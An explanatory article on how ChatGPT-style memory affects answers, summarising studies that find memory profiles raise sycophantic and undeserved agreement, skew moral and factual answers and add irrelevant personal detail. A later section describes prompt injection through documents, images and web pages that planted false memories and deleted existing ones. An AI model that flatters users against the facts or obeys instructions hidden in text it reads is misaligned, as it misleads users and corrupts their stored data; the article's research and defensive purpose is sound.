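In late April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made ChatGPT sycophantic, meaning too ready to flatter and agree. Willison quotes OpenAI as saying that memory had made the problem worse in some cases, "although we don’t have evidence that it broadly increases it". Researchers have since looked for such evidence, mostly with imitations of ChatGPT's memory.

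In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) gave 38 US college students a chatbot to use for two weeks, then had a language model condense each student's chats into a memory profile. They asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts from a Reddit forum, where members had judged the poster to be in the wrong. An answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong. The changes in the table are in percentage points.

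| Model | Sycophantic answers without context | Change with the student's chats | Change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | Not significant |

In three of the models, a short profile had a much larger effect than the chats it came from. Jain and colleagues suggest that the instruction to personalise that accompanied the profile may matter more than the facts in it. ChatGPT's 2025 prompt included a similar instruction to use the notes to improve replies.

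Agreeing with a user is a fault only when the user is wrong or the question is open, so Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) counted only undeserved agreement in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They tested 14 models on 3,298 messages written for invented people, with and without a one-paragraph profile of the person. The person's own profile raised undeserved agreement by an average of 7 percentage points, ranging from 0.3 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Someone else's profile had little effect, so extra text alone didn't cause the increase.

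The profile's effect also depended on its position, falling from 7 points to about 4 when the researchers put 32,000 tokens of unrelated maths, science and coding between the profile and the question. In the prompt Rehberger extracted from ChatGPT, the text about him came last, just before the conversation, which is closer to the setup with the larger effect. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe their experiment as a stress test, and it doesn't measure how often real users get undeserved agreement.

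*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) came closer to ChatGPT's setup by basing its system prompt partly on Rehberger's findings. The researchers gave 18 models lists of about ten invented memories, then asked 200 questions that should get the same objective answer whatever the user believed. The median model failed on about 97% of the questions, GPT-4o on 88% and GPT-5.2 on 59%.

Those figures make failures look more common than they are. The researchers used an automated search to find combinations that made models fail, and they counted a question as failed if any one of three answers was bad. A model that gave a bad answer about one time in four would have a 59% failure rate by that count. But turning the memories off substantially reduced failures, so they did contribute.

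These experiments are strong evidence that notes about a user can make a model more agreeable, though the size of the effect depends heavily on the model. For example, GPT-5.1 did better than GPT-4.1 Mini in Jain and colleagues' test, and GPT-5.2 did better than GPT-4o in Pulipaka and colleagues' test. None of the three experiments used ChatGPT's real memory.

In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025) tested ChatGPT's actual memory feature, using GPT-4o and three new accounts. They gave one account saved memories that matched typical Republican views on guns, abortion, diversity programmes and vaccination, and gave another the Democratic equivalents. On the third, they turned memory off and either entered the same views as custom instructions or left the custom instructions blank. They then asked eight questions that weren't directly about those topics.

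ChatGPT's answers varied with the persona's implied politics, mentioning "economy" and "local" more to the Republican persona and "democracy" and "global" more to the Democratic one. Saved memories and custom instructions had similar effects, which makes sense if the model receives both as text about the user. The study is small and relies on the researchers' interpretation of the answers, so it is better evidence that the answers shifted than of how much they shifted.

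It also shows how hard it is to control real memory in an experiment. When the researchers repeated their statements up to ten times, ChatGPT saved nothing. After eight prompts discussing abortion, it saved a long note, and then it saved "I support DEI programs" the first time they typed it.

### Wrong answers and irrelevant ones

*Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) measured models' accuracy with Mem0, MemOS and Zep, three commercial memory systems that developers can add to their chatbots. In its simulated chats, a user expressed a scientific or medical misconception, or a principle that would justify an immoral act. Each memory system turned the chat into notes, and a model then answered a related question with those notes in its prompt. The table gives GPT-5.2's accuracy.

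| What the model read before the question | Science and medicine | Moral questions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 87.9% | 94.8% |
| The whole earlier chat | 87.9% | 89.7% |
| Notes from Mem0 | 85.7% | 55.7% |
| Notes from MemOS | 86.3% | 62.3% |
| Notes from Zep | 85.7% | 78.6% |

The moral questions had two possible answers, so 55.7% is only slightly better than guessing. Mem0 added an average of 47 tokens, or about 35 words. The drop in science and medicine was only about two points.

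Bensal and colleagues blame the step that turns a chat into notes, because it can keep the user's claim and lose the assistant's correction. When the simulated user accepted the correction during the chat, the model with Mem0 switched to the wrong moral answer in 7% of cases instead of 42%.

In 2025, ChatGPT's list of recent chats also left out the assistant's replies. If a user stated something false and ChatGPT corrected her, the prompt for her next chat might therefore include her statement without the correction.

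Memory can also fix wrong answers in the same way. When the simulated user had been right, the notes corrected 72% to 87% of wrong answers to moral questions and 38% to 43% of wrong answers to science questions.

Sometimes a memory is true but irrelevant to the question. *OP-Bench* (2026), a test of excessive personalisation, treats it as a fault to add facts about the user when the question doesn't call for them. The Half Moon Bay sign is an example. In Pulipaka and colleagues' 200 tests of irrelevant memories, the median model failed 53%, GPT-4o 13% and GPT-5.2 4%. These cases, too, were deliberately difficult.

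The problem also occurs outside benchmarks. Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026) found in *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* that irrelevant memories interfere with a model's understanding of what the user wants. They report that their remedy resolved 80% of the bad cases seen in a large commercial assistant.

A simpler remedy is to add only memories that resemble the question, but this can remove useful ones. When Pulipaka and colleagues set a strict similarity threshold, failures from irrelevant memories fell from 50% to zero on average, but failures to use a helpful memory rose from 20% to 97%. That filter would keep Half Moon Bay out of the dog picture, but it might also omit the vegetarian's diet when the question is about dinner for six guests.

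### Memories that come from someone else's text

When ChatGPT reads a web page or document for a user, that text enters the same context window as the user's request. The model can't reliably distinguish text it should only summarise from instructions it should follow. If it treats something in the document as a request to remember, it may call the bio tool, which stores a note the user never asked for and that may be false. Later chats then start with the note in context, even though the document is no longer there.

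Rehberger showed on Embrace The Red in 2024 that a document from a connected Google Drive, an uploaded image and, less reliably, a web page could plant false memories in ChatGPT. The false memories appeared in his settings and affected a new chat. He could create dozens at once, and he could also get ChatGPT to delete all existing ones.

OpenAI closed Rehberger's report as a "Model Safety Issue" rather than a security vulnerability. He disagreed because outsiders could change stored information that affects every later conversation. His position seems stronger because, unlike a bad answer, a false memory stays after the chat ends until someone notices it. He found that ChatGPT's browsing tool had become harder to mislead and believed that OpenAI had quietly added protections, though they didn't always work.

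In spring 2025, Rehberger wrote that unwanted memory writes of this kind were still possible. That was well over a year ago, so it doesn't show whether they work in ChatGPT today. The underlying weakness may be hard to remove. In an October 2025 essay that Willison quotes, Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan argue that prompt injection may be unsolvable in current language models, because nothing marks which parts of the text have authority.

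Rehberger advised users to click on "Memory updated" notices and check their saved memories regularly. Checking still makes sense, but the notices help less with dreaming, which updates memory in the background. It is unclear how dreaming treats a false statement in a document a user pastes into a chat.

### Reading a transcript as evidence

Suppose a woman asks ChatGPT, "Should I confront my brother?" and it answers that she should, given what he did with their mother's savings. Nothing earlier in the chat mentions savings. The detail could have come from a saved memory or an older chat, which an exported log may not show. Someone reading only the log might conclude that the model invented the accusation or that part of the log had been removed.

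Willison's photo test is a small, documented example of this problem. The log alone would have looked like evidence of the model's skill with images, but Willison interpreted it differently because of what he knew about his earlier chats.

Some researchers turn off ChatGPT's memory before testing it. *Comparative performance of ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek*, a study using a Chinese medical examination, turned off Memory and Custom Instructions before collecting answers. *ChatGPT, Gemini, and Claude in clinical and dermoscopic image analysis* kept ChatGPT's memory off throughout its study of skin-cancer images. *More details, less variability?*, a study of exercise plans, instead opened a new window for each test, which clears the transcript but leaves saved memories and the profile in place. The paper acknowledges that memory might still have carried over.

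Researchers who want to study ordinary use need to leave memory on. For *Biased or Personalized?* (2026), participants built personal websites with their own ChatGPT accounts, then privately reviewed their stored memories before discussing them in an interview. This approach is more realistic, but it makes it harder to tell which parts of a website came from memory and which from the current chat. Whether memory is on or off, readers need to know what settings the researchers used and on what date.

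Jain and colleagues mention a man who, over a 300-hour conversation with ChatGPT, became convinced that he had discovered a new mathematical formula. They offer this as a possible effect of sycophancy and don't claim that memory caused it. Investigators can rarely choose the settings before an incident, so in a case like this they would need to find out whether the model was responding only to the current chat or also to notes from earlier ones. Starting a new chat might have helped if the length of the conversation was the cause, but if ChatGPT had saved his belief in the formula as a fact about him, that note could have carried the belief into the new chat.

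In court, the parties may also dispute whose words a memory contains. The model wrote the sentence "User plans to leave her husband," although it looks like something the user said. The model may have broadened an offhand remark, treated a piece of fiction as fact, or taken the claim from someone else's document. Another person may also have been using the account.

An expert can sometimes trace a saved note to the user message just before it. For *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, researchers searched those messages for requests to save a note in English, Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu, and tuned the search to exclude casual questions like "do you remember the news?" If the original chat survives, a lawyer could use the same method to check whether the user probably asked for the note. The method wouldn't show whether the note was true or whether it was in the prompt for a later answer.

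Investigators who think memory may matter should therefore preserve more than the transcript, because saved memories, the memory summary, custom instructions and memory settings can all change after the chat. Dated screenshots taken soon afterward would at least show what was in the account at that time.

### Testing one answer

A user who suspects that memory affected an answer can ask the question again without it. Temporary chats suit this test, because they don't add to memory and she can choose whether each one is personalised. For the dinner menu, the test could go like this:

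1. She copies the original question exactly and uses the same model and attachments.
2. She decides in advance what to look for, such as whether the menu contains meat.
3. She asks the question in five personalised temporary chats and five unpersonalised ones, alternating between them and starting a new chat each time.
4. She counts the menus with meat in each group.

One chat of each kind isn't enough, because a model can give different answers to an identical prompt. If half of all menus were meatless regardless of memory, a quarter of pairs would still have a meatless menu in the personalised chat and meat in the other. If all five personalised menus were meatless and all five others contained meat, chance would be a poor explanation, because five meatless menus out of ten would all fall in the personalised group only about once in 252 times.

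Ordinary variation affects factual answers too. For *ChatGPT Responses in Hard Flaccid Syndrome*, researchers asked ChatGPT 16 medical questions twice, four days apart, and the accuracy rating changed for two of the 16 answers. Someone who had changed a memory setting between sessions might easily have blamed the setting for the difference.

A user can test one memory by pasting its text into an unpersonalised chat before asking the question. *ConMem* (2026) describes a more formal version, in which an automated judge compares the answer under test with a control answer to assess whether the memory materially changed it, and whether the change was useful, unnecessary or risky. If pasting in "User is vegetarian" removes the meat from a suggested menu, that sentence is enough to cause the change. But it may not have caused the original change, since a profile note or custom instruction could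 have had the same effect.

The basic comparison also can't identify which feature caused a difference between the groups, because an unpersonalised chat leaves out saved memories, custom instructions and plugins together. An unpersonalised prompt still contains OpenAI's instructions and, in rare high-risk situations, may contain a safety summary of earlier chats.

If the two groups look alike, the memory may still have been in the prompt without changing the feature she counted. For example, if the model would have suggested vegetarian dishes anyway, a note about her diet might not affect whether the menu contains meat but might still change how the dishes are described.

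The test also uses the current ChatGPT, and both her memory and the model may have changed since June. A clear difference in October would make memory a more likely explanation for the meatless menu in June, but it couldn't show what the June prompt contained.
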